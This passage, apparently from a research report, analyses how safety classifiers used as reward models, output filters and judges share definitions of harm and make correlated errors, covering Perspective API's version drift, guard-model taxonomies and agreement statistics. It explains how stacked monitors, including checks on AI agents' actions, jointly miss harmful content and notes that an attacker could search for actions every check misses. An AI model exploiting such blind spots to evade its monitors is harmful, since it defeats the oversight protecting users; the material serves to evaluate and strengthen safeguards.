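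A narrow fault can take even less training to correct. NVIDIA found that an early version of its model sometimes tried to use software tools it did not have. After 50 steps of preference training, the rate of such errors on GPQA fell from 8.3 to 0.7 percent. A program can detect this mistake, but correcting a definition of harm requires new judgments about what is harmful.

Some newer designs reduce the work. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a reward model that takes a written safety policy as input, so a developer can revise the policy without relabeling the data. The language model would still need further training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids that step as well by applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

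Removing a mistaken penalty may not be enough to bring back the answers it suppressed, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the model produces. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question in its first stage. When the friendly reading of the slur made up 8 percent of answers, a sample of 16 would have included it about 74 percent of the time. At 0.5 percent of answers, a sample would include it only about 8 percent of the time. A developer would probably have to write examples of the missing answers and fine-tune the model on them first.

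## Moderating and grading a model with the classifier that shaped it

If the same classifier supplies the reward during training, filters the model's outputs and grades the model, the filtering and grading will both miss the harmful answers that the reward failed to penalize.

The worked example on rewards ended with a model that gave harmful answers 6.7 percent of the time, and the classifier missed most of them. The next table compares the reward classifier and an independent classifier as output filters for that model. The independent classifier misses a quarter of all harmful answers, as the reward classifier did before training. The reward classifier is again the judge in the last column. All figures are shares of the answers the model writes.

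| Output filter | Harmful answers that reach users | Harmful answers that the judge counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| The reward classifier | 5.8% | 0% |
| An independent classifier | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Reusing the reward classifier as the output filter stops only 13 percent of the remaining harm, because training has already removed most of what it can recognize. The judge then gives this system a perfect score. The system with the independent filter lets through less than a third as much harm but gets a slightly worse score.

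### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks read the same harmful answers and each misses a share *m* of them. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the checks are independent and 1 if they always miss the same answers. The probability that both miss an answer is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the rate at which two independent checks both miss. Two identical checks both miss at rate *m*, so overlap can add at most *m* − *m*², or *m*(1 − *m*). The correlation is the fraction of this maximum that occurs.

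Overlap has the opposite effect on harmless text. If either check can block an answer, two independent checks together block more harmless answers than two identical ones.

| Correlation | Harmful answers that both miss, if each misses 10% | Harmless answers that at least one flags, if each flags 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% |

Each added independent check increases the share of harmless text that is wrongly flagged. Three independent checks that each wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless text together flag 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent, while three identical checks still flag 2 percent. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, the independent checks would block about 39,000 more than the identical ones.

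The formula is a simplification because the stages of a real pipeline act on different texts. A pretraining filter screens web pages, a moderation filter screens conversations, and a judge grades answers to test prompts. The formula fits best when a judge grades answers that an output filter has also screened. Earlier stages affect later checks by changing which harmful answers the model still gives.

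A single correlation also doesn't show differences between kinds of harm. Two checks may make unrelated mistakes about threats and still both miss every harmful answer in a category that their shared guideline omits. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, treats it separately from independent failures. If a common cause defeats both checks with probability *q*, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the probability that both fail is *q* + (1 − *q*)*q*₁*q*₂. When *q*₁ and *q*₂ are small, even a small *q* can make up most of this probability.

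Suppose a shared guideline omits a category that makes up 2 percent of harmful answers, and both checks miss all of it. If each also independently misses 8.2 percent of the other harmful answers, each misses 10 percent overall. Both miss the same 2.7 percent of harmful answers, instead of the 1 percent expected if all their misses were independent, and the omitted category accounts for three quarters of that 2.7 percent. Halving both classifiers' miss rates on the listed categories would lower the joint rate only to 2.2 percent, while adding the missing category to the guideline could lower it much more.

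### Correlated errors in practice

Developers often justify using several imperfect safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes an ideal case where five independent techniques each fail 1 percent of the time, so all five fail together only once in ten billion cases. Recent measurements show how far from independent real checks can be.

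Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, 1.1 percent of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2 percent did. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.43.

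Pairing a judge with a set of text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent of the actions, and the rules and a judge together missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies made errors almost as similar as those of judges from the same company. The judges had much the same instructions, so changing the model but not the instructions may add little protection.

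Yang could not determine why the judges failed together. Some actions may be hard for any language model to assess, and estimates of the share of excess joint misses this explains ranged from 32 to 62 percent. There was also too little data to prove that the rules and the judges were independent.

Independence alone doesn't make a check useful, either. The rules missed 53 percent of actions of a kind they had not been written for. Adding more rules cut their own miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A developer who looked only at each check's own accuracy would have overestimated the benefit of adding them. The test also didn't include an attacker, who could look for actions that every check misses.

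Language models share errors in other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from HELM, Stanford University's public evaluation of language models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

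A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A judge model from a different company may therefore be much less independent than it appears.

The researchers also tested how such similarity affects grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for other models. Less accurate models looked better than they were, because the judge accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself. This effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. More accurate models looked worse than they were, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong wherever it was mistaken. A judge of harm would similarly pass harmful answers it fails to recognize, and might mark down a model that handles a disputed case better than it does.

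*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, and that question difficulty explained little of the trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions, although some answers may have been in the models' training data.

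Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The equivalent number for *N* forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ is *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]. With the measured correlation of 0.68, even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to only 1/0.68, or about 1.5. A panel of judges made from one model would have the same weakness if the judges' errors were equally correlated.

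These studies used exam questions and forecasts, so their figures don't apply directly to judgments of harm. But the models made similar errors even without sharing a harm guideline, and giving several judges the same guideline would probably make their errors more alike.

### Perspective as labeler, filter and grader

Researchers used Perspective API at every step described here except as a live filter on a commercial chatbot. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most influential example, a test that Welbl and colleagues later used to grade models trained on text filtered with Perspective.

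Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from a large web corpus with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Perspective also scores a model's continuations, and any prompt or continuation scoring above 0.5 counts as toxic.

Among other ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, the same paper tested further training on text labeled non-toxic. After this training, 23 percent of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, down from 48 percent. Perspective's scores determined which sentences became prompts, which text GPT-2 trained on and how it did on the test.

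Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgment. They agreed with it on 88 of 100 texts written by people and 80 of 100 written by GPT-2. That difference could be due to chance. But the correlation between their ratings and Perspective's scores was also lower for the GPT-2 texts, at 0.65 compared with 0.83, so Perspective was probably less reliable on machine-written text, which is what the test uses it to grade.

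Other researchers used Perspective to score entire pretraining datasets. The methods in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) required these scores because they add toxicity information to training text instead of removing toxic text. The paper acknowledges that Perspective's bias against marginalized groups could affect the results, and notes that the methods would work with another classifier.

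*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) identifies a possible mismatch between Perspective's design and its use in testing language models. Jigsaw built Perspective for comments that people write to one another, but a language model can also harm someone who never reads its answer, for example by repeating a stereotype about them.

Reclaimed slurs show why a rule that suits one stage may not suit another. Welbl and colleagues did not tell their human raters to make allowances for reclaimed terms, because a language model has no identity and so cannot belong to the group that reclaimed the word. That rule is defensible for grading a model's output, but applied to pretraining data it would remove posts by people who do belong to the group. Rauh and colleagues warn that labeling all such documents harmful would probably make a model worse at the language around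 those words.

### What the survey measured

Hartmann and colleagues describe the use of Perspective as a loop. Researchers labeled data with it, trained models on the labels and then graded those models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labeled. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would do well on these tests because they contained the same mistakes.

Their survey supports parts of this account. Besides the 90 papers on filtering training data and evaluating language models, it includes 83 that used Perspective as a baseline for other toxicity detectors, 50 that used it to study online discussions and 18 critiques. The researchers searched three databases, found 768 records and obtained the full text of 397. One researcher categorized the papers by hand, mostly from short excerpts around each mention of Perspective, and consulted the whole paper when the excerpts were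 unclear. A language model also categorized the papers as a check, and its labels for the type of use matched the researcher's 80 percent of the time. The researcher then reviewed every mismatch and changed three labels.

These counts measure how widely researchers used Perspective, but not how many models went through the whole loop. Each paper has only one category, so a paper whose researchers used Perspective both to filter and to grade counts once. For instance, Hartmann and colleagues cite the paper by Welbl and colleagues as an example of filtering, although Welbl's team also used Perspective for grading. Hartmann's team acknowledges that its account of the loop rests on "convergent qualitative evidence" and the literature search. The team did not measure whether errors grew from one round to the next.

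Some experiments show that Perspective's errors could distort its grades. Welbl and colleagues gave their models tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English as prompts. After the strictest filtering, Perspective labeled at least one continuation as toxic for 22 percent of the prompts in African American English and 14 percent of those in white-aligned English. When people rated a sample of the continuations on a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity was 0.02 for African American English and 0.04 for white-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error.

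The human ratings covered only 100 continuations per group and measured average toxicity, while Perspective's figures depend on the worst of 25 continuations. Still, a developer who relied on Perspective alone would have concluded that the model responded worse to one dialect, and might have filtered out even more text in that dialect. This is evidence of a biased grade in one experiment, but it does not establish that the whole field was caught in a feedback loop.

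### Rescoring the same text

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how Jigsaw's updates to Perspective affected test results. Users could not choose an older version of Perspective.

In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. Although the text had not changed, fewer prompts were labeled toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite a drop of 49 percent, but the counts in Pozzobon and colleagues' table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46 percent. The number of full sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from about 25,000 to 5,228.

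Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. Between the older version and the newer one, the score for the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose for some sentences with unusual spellings of swear words, in one case from 0.21 to 0.91.

After these corrections, anyone using Perspective to moderate comments automatically got better scores on new comments. The corrections did not change models that developers had already pretrained on text filtered with the older version. If that filter had removed harmless pages about Indonesian football, a model would still lack them unless its developer filtered the data again and retrained it.

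The updates also made old and new test results incomparable. In a plain-language summary with the same title, Pozzobon (2023) gives the example of GPT-3. Its average worst score on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when the researchers rescored its old output. A new model that scored 0.62 in 2023 might have looked like an improvement on GPT-3 even though it was no less toxic.

This affected HELM, whose toxicity test was based on RealToxicityPrompts. HELM scored each model's output when the model was added to the ranking and kept that score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. On HELM's main toxicity measure, 13 models' scores changed, and there were 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first place is least toxic, although its answers were the same. The least toxic models hardly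 moved, so the top of the ranking was still informative.

Research on new methods had the same problem. A paper published months earlier had compared its new technique with older methods using the older methods' published scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods with the same version of the classifier, the new technique's average worst toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent, but it compared less favorably with the others than its paper had reported.

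Some studies mixed two versions of Perspective in one result. They kept the 2020 labels that divided prompts into toxic and non-toxic, but scored the models' continuations with the current version. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts and the continuations, the models looked more toxic than they had under the mixed method.

### Comparability and separate classifiers

Comparability was a good reason to keep grading with Perspective. An error in its scores may matter little when comparing two similar models if it affects both equally.

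This argument requires a classifier that stays fixed, and Perspective changed over time. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a public ranking keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the ranking's operators should rescore all the older models too. The argument also supports sharing a classifier only for grading. A developer can grade models with a common classifier to compare them and still filter training data with a different one.

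Welbl and colleagues partly followed this approach. They graded their model with Perspective but filtered its output with a separate classifier, so that Perspective would not do both. The model generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first that the filter scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, the filter returned the one with the lowest score.

| Method | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation |
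|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest pretraining filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter only | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

The output filter did better than the strictest pretraining filter even though a different classifier did the grading. Its success therefore can't be explained by a grader that simply repeated the filter's own classifications.

However, the separation was incomplete. Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective for the pretraining filter because it most closely matched the automatic test. The output filter was trained on Civil Comments, a set of about two million comments that Jigsaw also used for a public competition. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that datasets like this one underpin Perspective. The output filter and the judge therefore had different weights but probably learned much the same definition of toxicity.

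Even the human raters used an adapted version of Perspective's annotation instructions. They found many texts that Perspective had scored wrongly under its own definition, but they were less likely to notice harm that the definition leaves out, such as a polite answer that repeats a stereotype. Welbl and colleagues recognize that their measure of toxicity covers only one kind of harm.

Robotics researchers face a similar problem. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that a guardrail built on the same kind of model as the robot's controls may fail when they do, and calls for ways to measure that risk. Using two classifiers helps, but a developer also needs to know how often both miss the same harmful content.

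### The shutdown and the archived scores

Perspective's closure on December 31, 2026 will end retraining but also new measurements. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. It is not offering direct help to users moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May 22 and August 28, 2026, and time-stamped each one because Perspective does not show its version number. The archive contains record identifiers and six scores per text but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets. About 4 percent of the records have no score, mostly because Perspective does not support their language.

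The archive will let researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. They can't use it to grade the next language model, whose answers don't exist yet. The archive also preserves the 2026 version of Perspective, which may differ greatly from the versions that researchers used to filter older corpora. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines, which would help with both problems.

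Jigsaw's labels will remain in use through Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, which was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions. OpenAI's moderation service has its own categories, but the name "latest" can refer to a different model after each update, so researchers who use it may again see scores change over time.

A new classifier may also repeat the old one's errors for other reasons. Chance and Chang compared Perspective with four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on reclaimed slurs. None reliably agreed with members of the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. A pipeline that used several of these systems could therefore still make the same error, even though their developers and policies differ.

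### How quickly moderation can change

Moderation is the easiest stage to correct. Welbl and colleagues could try a different threshold for the output filter by changing one number, but each new threshold for the pretraining filter required training a new model, which took about five days on 128 specialized chips. Current commercial systems are far larger than their model, so retraining one would take much more computation.

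Some systems let a developer change the definition without retraining. In the comparison by Chance and Chang, only systems that take their policy from the prompt responded to a new description of reclaimed language. Even in those systems, the new description changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Rewriting a prompt takes minutes, but the developer still has to test whether the classifier follows it.

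Correcting a moderation filter can leave the underlying model unchanged. If a developer tightens the filter to stop a newly discovered kind of harm, the model can still produce it, and anyone who runs a copy without the filter will see it. Similarly, if a developer loosens the filter to allow the friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed slur, users can send it the same day, but the model has seen few examples of its friendly use and may still answer as if someone had been insulted.

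## How much definitions of harm differ

A developer loses little by using one definition of harm at every stage if other reasonable definitions would flag nearly the same text. Two classifiers may disagree because one has a category that the other lacks, and adding that category takes new labels. They may also draw the line at different points within a shared category, which may only need a new threshold to fix. Or one may misapply its own policy, which better training can correct without changing the definition.

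### Different categories

Egal and Taskin, who found no category for a child reporting abuse, also sorted their 174 categories by what each describes. The table adds up their counts by type of taxonomy.

| Taxonomies | Model's output | User's intent | User's situation | Unclear or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight classifiers and filters | 57 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Seven child-safety frameworks | 35 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
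| MLCommons benchmark | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's usage policy | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 15 | 30 |

Among the deployed classifiers, only OpenAI's has a category for the user's own situation, which covers people who say they are harming themselves or intend to. This count depends partly on the coding, since NVIDIA's Aegis taxonomy also includes expressions of self-harm intent, but in a category that Egal and Taskin coded as output. The child-safety frameworks have 14 categories for the user's own situation, 10 of which concern harm from the AI system itself, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

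Categories with similar names can also cover different text. Llama Guard's category for violent crimes covers answers that enable, encourage or endorse them, while OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury. An accurate news report about a stabbing fits OpenAI's definition but not Llama Guard's. OpenAI's definition might suit a children's game, but a pretraining filter that used it would remove a lot of news.

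A guard model can score poorly on a test built around another developer's policy because the two define harm by different categories, even if it detects its own categories well. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes an in-house set of 1,412 Chinese prompts on politically sensitive topics, of which the Qwen team labeled 862 harmful. Other developers' guards had F1 scores between 5.7 and 48.3 on these prompts, while Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6 in strict mode. Language does not explain the gap, since the NVIDIA guard that scored 5.7 scored 60.7 on a Chinese translation of WildGuard's test prompts.

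A score of 5.7 means that NVIDIA's guard caught at most 5 percent of the prompts that Qwen considered harmful. This would be a serious failure in a guard meant to enforce Qwen's policy, but these guards enforce other policies. Llama Guard 3, which scored 19.8, covers false information about elections and defamation of living people, but not political falsehoods in general. A filter that flagged every prompt in the set would have scored 75.8, higher than every guard from another developer and Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode (72.3). The scores measure how well each guard fits Qwen's policy and are weak evidence of how well it would enforce a different one.

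Qwen's written definition is fairly narrow. It covers deliberate, demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures when those falsehoods could deceive the public or cause social harm. The test set is in-house, so outsiders can't easily check whether its labels follow that definition or a broader idea of political sensitivity.

### Different strictness

The Qwen team also measured how much the treatment of borderline text affects results. It trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with and without the "controversial" label, which marks text that a strict and a loose model had classified differently. The table gives F1 scores on prompts from Aegis and from an OpenAI moderation test set.

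| Version of Qwen3Guard-4B | Aegis | OpenAI's set |
|---|---|---|
| No controversial label | 86.1 | 70.2 |
| Controversial counted as unsafe | 90.9 | 67.9 |
| Controversial counted as safe | 75.3 | 80.2 |

Strict mode does better on Aegis, and loose mode does better on the set with more permissive labels, as with the largest model on Aegis and ToxicChat.

Differing definitions of harm affect comparisons between guards. WildGuard beat the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma by 19 points on Aegis but lost to it by 10 on OpenAI's set. Qwen3Guard-8B has a strict mode and a loose mode, and its published average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever did better on each test. Its average would be 86.2 with strict mode throughout or 86.3 with loose, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard. Choosing the mode to fit the policy is reasonable for a developer who knows which policy to enforce,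 but a developer who reuses one setting at every stage gives up that advantage.

Strictness varied more for users' prompts than for models' answers. In the same experiment, switching modes changed scores by up to 15.6 points on prompts but by no more than 6.8 on answers. The Qwen team suggests that some dataset creators let doubtful requests through because the model can still answer them safely, while others prefer to block them. Labels made for screening requests may therefore be poorly suited to teaching a model which answers to give.

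General-purpose language models also differ in how they describe their own rules. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), four models gave the same type of rule for only 5 of 45 harm categories. GPT-4.1 described rules that adapt to context for 71 percent of the categories, while a DeepSeek model and a Llama model described absolute rules for more than 70 percent. But the models often broke their stated rules, so these descriptions are weak evidence of how they would judge actual text.

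### Plain errors

Llama Guard 3 and 4 have the same list of categories, so any difference between them must come from how they learned to apply it. On the English prompt sets in Qwen's comparison, Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.4 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9. On one set of Arabic answers, Llama Guard 3 scored 62.6 and Llama Guard 4 scored 46.8. Some of this could be a difference in strictness, but the large drop in Arabic looks more like error.

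Changing a policy's wording without changing its meaning is a cleaner test. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant details to a policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, flipped 2.5 to 10.5 percent of judges' verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. These flips were errors because the definition of harm hadn't changed. When the researchers reworded policies, different judges changed their verdicts on mostly different items, so a second model could catch many such errors even if it used the same policy.

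Changing the list of harm categories in a moderation model's prompt can have little effect on its performance. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Llama Guard 4 performed almost equally well with its own list and a different one, perhaps because its training affected its output more than the list in its prompt did.

Annotators' errors can look like differences of opinion. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied the DICES chatbot conversations that Aroyo's team had collected. For each annotator, they trained a simple model to find rules that predicted that person's labels, then compared the rules with ones learned from safety experts' labels. They found an error that clearer instructions could correct. Some annotators had marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although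 their task was to judge the chatbot's answer.

Other annotators marked an answer unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or if it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled these answers safe, but Oesterling and colleagues argue that the policy did not settle either case. More training would only teach annotators the experts' interpretation of the policy.

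### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree on most items simply because most items are safe. If each flags 5 percent of texts at random, they will agree on 90.5 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge flags text. As in the earlier agreement figures, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If these two judges agreed on 95 percent of texts, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095, or 0.47.

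*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard as judges of answers to harmful requests. The two judges agreed on 98.3 percent of 1,175 answers to single direct requests. They would have agreed on about 95 percent by chance, so kappa was only 0.65.

Agreement was lower on 290 answers from attacks that can take several turns. GPT-5.2 separated full compliance with a harmful request from partial compliance, while WildGuard only marked answers as harmful or not. Kappa was 0.28 if only full compliance counted as harmful and 0.53 if partial compliance counted too. WildGuard flagged 59 percent of the answers, while GPT-5.2 found full compliance in 35 percent and at least partial compliance in 69 percent. WildGuard's threshold therefore fell between the two, and much of the apparent disagreement came from a difference in strictness.

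Human annotators also disagreed about which answers complied. Two annotators labeled 50 answers from a sample with many borderline cases, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.56 for full compliance and 0.69 when partial compliance also counted.

The direction of disagreements can help distinguish a difference in strictness from random error. When Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 on 190 answers, the models disagreed 14 times about whether an answer fully complied. GPT-4o labeled the answer full compliance all 14 times, whereas random errors would have gone in both directions.

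A single kappa value can also hide a category of harm that one guard lacks. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) put dangerous questions to five language models, with and without Wikipedia articles to draw on, and used three guard models to grade the answers. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. The table shows the share of answers each guard flagged.

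| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The overall rates are similar, but ShieldGemma flagged almost no answers about fraud. Its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and fraud fits none of them well. On chemical weapons, which Llama Guard's list also covers, ShieldGemma flagged twice as many answers as Llama Guard did. This difference could be due to strictness or error, and we can't tell which from the rates alone.

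The benchmark counts an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three guards flag it. Because ShieldGemma hardly ever flags fraud, an answer on that subject in effect counts as unsafe only if Llama Guard and WildGuard both flag it.

Even when every judge has the same instructions, agreement can also depend on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same answers in six languages. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges. For answers about violence and other overt harms, alpha was between 0.42 and 0.61, depending on the language. For professional advice and automated decisions, such as estimating someone's credit score, alpha was slightly below zero in every language, even though the judges'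 verdicts matched 74 to 79 percent of the time.

One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most answers in the second group unsafe, with the explanation that language models should not give such advice. The other judges passed most of them. All the judges had the same instructions, which included checking whether an answer was safe but evidently did not make clear whether giving professional advice is itself a harm.

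### Languages and cultures

Translation has a fairly modest effect on guards. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on matching text in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Average scores were 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages on a 100-point measure of how well a model separates harmful text from safe text.

Local norms can matter much more, even in English. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 93.9 on general English prompts but 56.7 on English requests for content that promotes things people should not do in a particular country. The drop is not entirely due to culture, because the two sets contain different proportions of harmful prompts, which affects this measure. The benchmark's guideline requires text to be appropriate to a country's traditions and regulations, and Llama Guard's policy does not, so part of the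 low score reflects a different definition of harm, as in Qwen's political test.

Local annotators also disagreed with one another more about cultural content than about general topics. For example, some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not. Tasawong and colleagues label content "sensitive" when there is no clear majority. They score sensitive prompts as safe, reasoning that a model can still handle them with care, but score sensitive answers as harmful.

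Agreement about harm can vary more with a prompt's category than with its language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators ranged from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions, while it was 0.63 for Kannada and 0.69 for Hindi.

Raters' cultural backgrounds also affect their safety ratings in ways that age, gender and ethnicity do not explain. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that report both raters' demographics and where they come from. They grouped countries into cultural zones based on a worldwide survey of values. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped predict safety ratings even after controlling for demographics.

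Cultural zones accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation between raters on average, but small average differences can still change labels. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of items are likely to be wrongly labeled safe if the raters do not adequately represent different cultures. They also found that language models cannot reliably replace the missing raters but can help find the items that people from different cultures should review.

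### The MLCommons taxonomy

The closest thing to a common standard is the list of 12 hazards in AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025) presents the list as a step toward an international standard that would give industry, researchers and regulators a common language. Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard draw on the list, but *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) notes that several organizations still use their own definitions.

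The case for a common list of harms is strong. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, could not compare their classifier directly with guards such as WildGuard because the categories did not match. Abdelnasser and colleagues used the MLCommons categories to compare how models handle each kind of harm in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. A common list also spares small teams from compiling their own and lets regulators ask every company about the same hazards. If MLCommons filled a gap in its list, many developers would have a reason to fill it too.

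A shared list can reduce disagreement about which subjects to cover, but developers can still interpret categories such as "specialized advice" differently.

| System or researchers | Treatment of specialized advice |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Covers answers that contain specialized financial, medical or legal advice |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | Covers harmful or unqualified advice that lacks proper disclaimers |
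| da Cruz Filho and colleagues | Covers harmful specialized advice and other harm in the form of advice |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Excluded as often poorly defined and dependent on context |

A correct, carefully qualified answer about a drug dose would violate the first definition but not the second. Both systems could report results for "specialized advice" under the same standard, and a reader would not know that they had measured different things. The six judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study agreed no better than chance on specialized advice.

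Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also merged the 12 hazards into seven categories and added leaks of confidential company information. Llama Guard 3 labeled their training data, so their classifier learned that model's interpretation of the standard. They chose Llama Guard 3 because it did best among the guards they tested, but its average F1 score across the categories was only 51.7.

Two guard models can agree without using the same list of harm categories. WildGuard has its own categories, but it agreed with Llama Guard 3 more closely than ShieldGemma agreed with either. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 flagged answers about fraud and cyberattacks at similar rates, so similar coverage may matter more for agreement than a shared standard.

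### Omissions that separate taxonomies share

Using several taxonomies does not guarantee that one will cover what another omits. Egal and Taskin audited 17 taxonomies from many different organizations, and none has a category for a child's report of abuse. More than 30 child-safety experts helped develop one of them, KORA, but its category for domestic harm and neglect covers content that excuses or romanticizes such conditions, not a child's report of living in them. Egal and Taskin found the same omission in Arabic safety benchmarks. Measuring agreement between classifiers would not reveal the omission, because classifiers that all fail to flag the child's message agree perfectly.

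Adding a category for children's reports of abuse would be difficult. Children often mention that a parent yelled at them, so a classifier sensitive enough to catch reports of abuse would also flag many ordinary complaints. Alerting a parent could be dangerous if that parent is the abuser. Any detection also requires inspecting what children write in private.

The guideline for judging answers would need to change too. A reward model trained on labels from the DICES annotators who objected to follow-up questions could penalize the open question the child needs.

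## Auditing a pipeline for a shared definition

An audit can show which stages of a pipeline share a definition of harm, how much harm they miss together, and which stage is responsible. The developer's staff can carry out every step. Outsiders can do part of each step, and much more if the developer publishes its weights and data.

| Step | What an insider can do | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
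| Trace | Read the code, guidelines and label records | Read model cards, papers and legally required summaries |
| Compare | Rescore removed documents, rewarded answers and live decisions | Rescore public text and the answers a public model gives |
| Judge | Have people judge samples drawn at known rates | Have people judge public samples and replies to test messages |
| Swap | Retrain small copies of the developer's own pipeline | Train small models with public data and classifiers |
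| Repeat | Rerun the tests before each update | Rerun them after noticing an update |

### Tracing the definition

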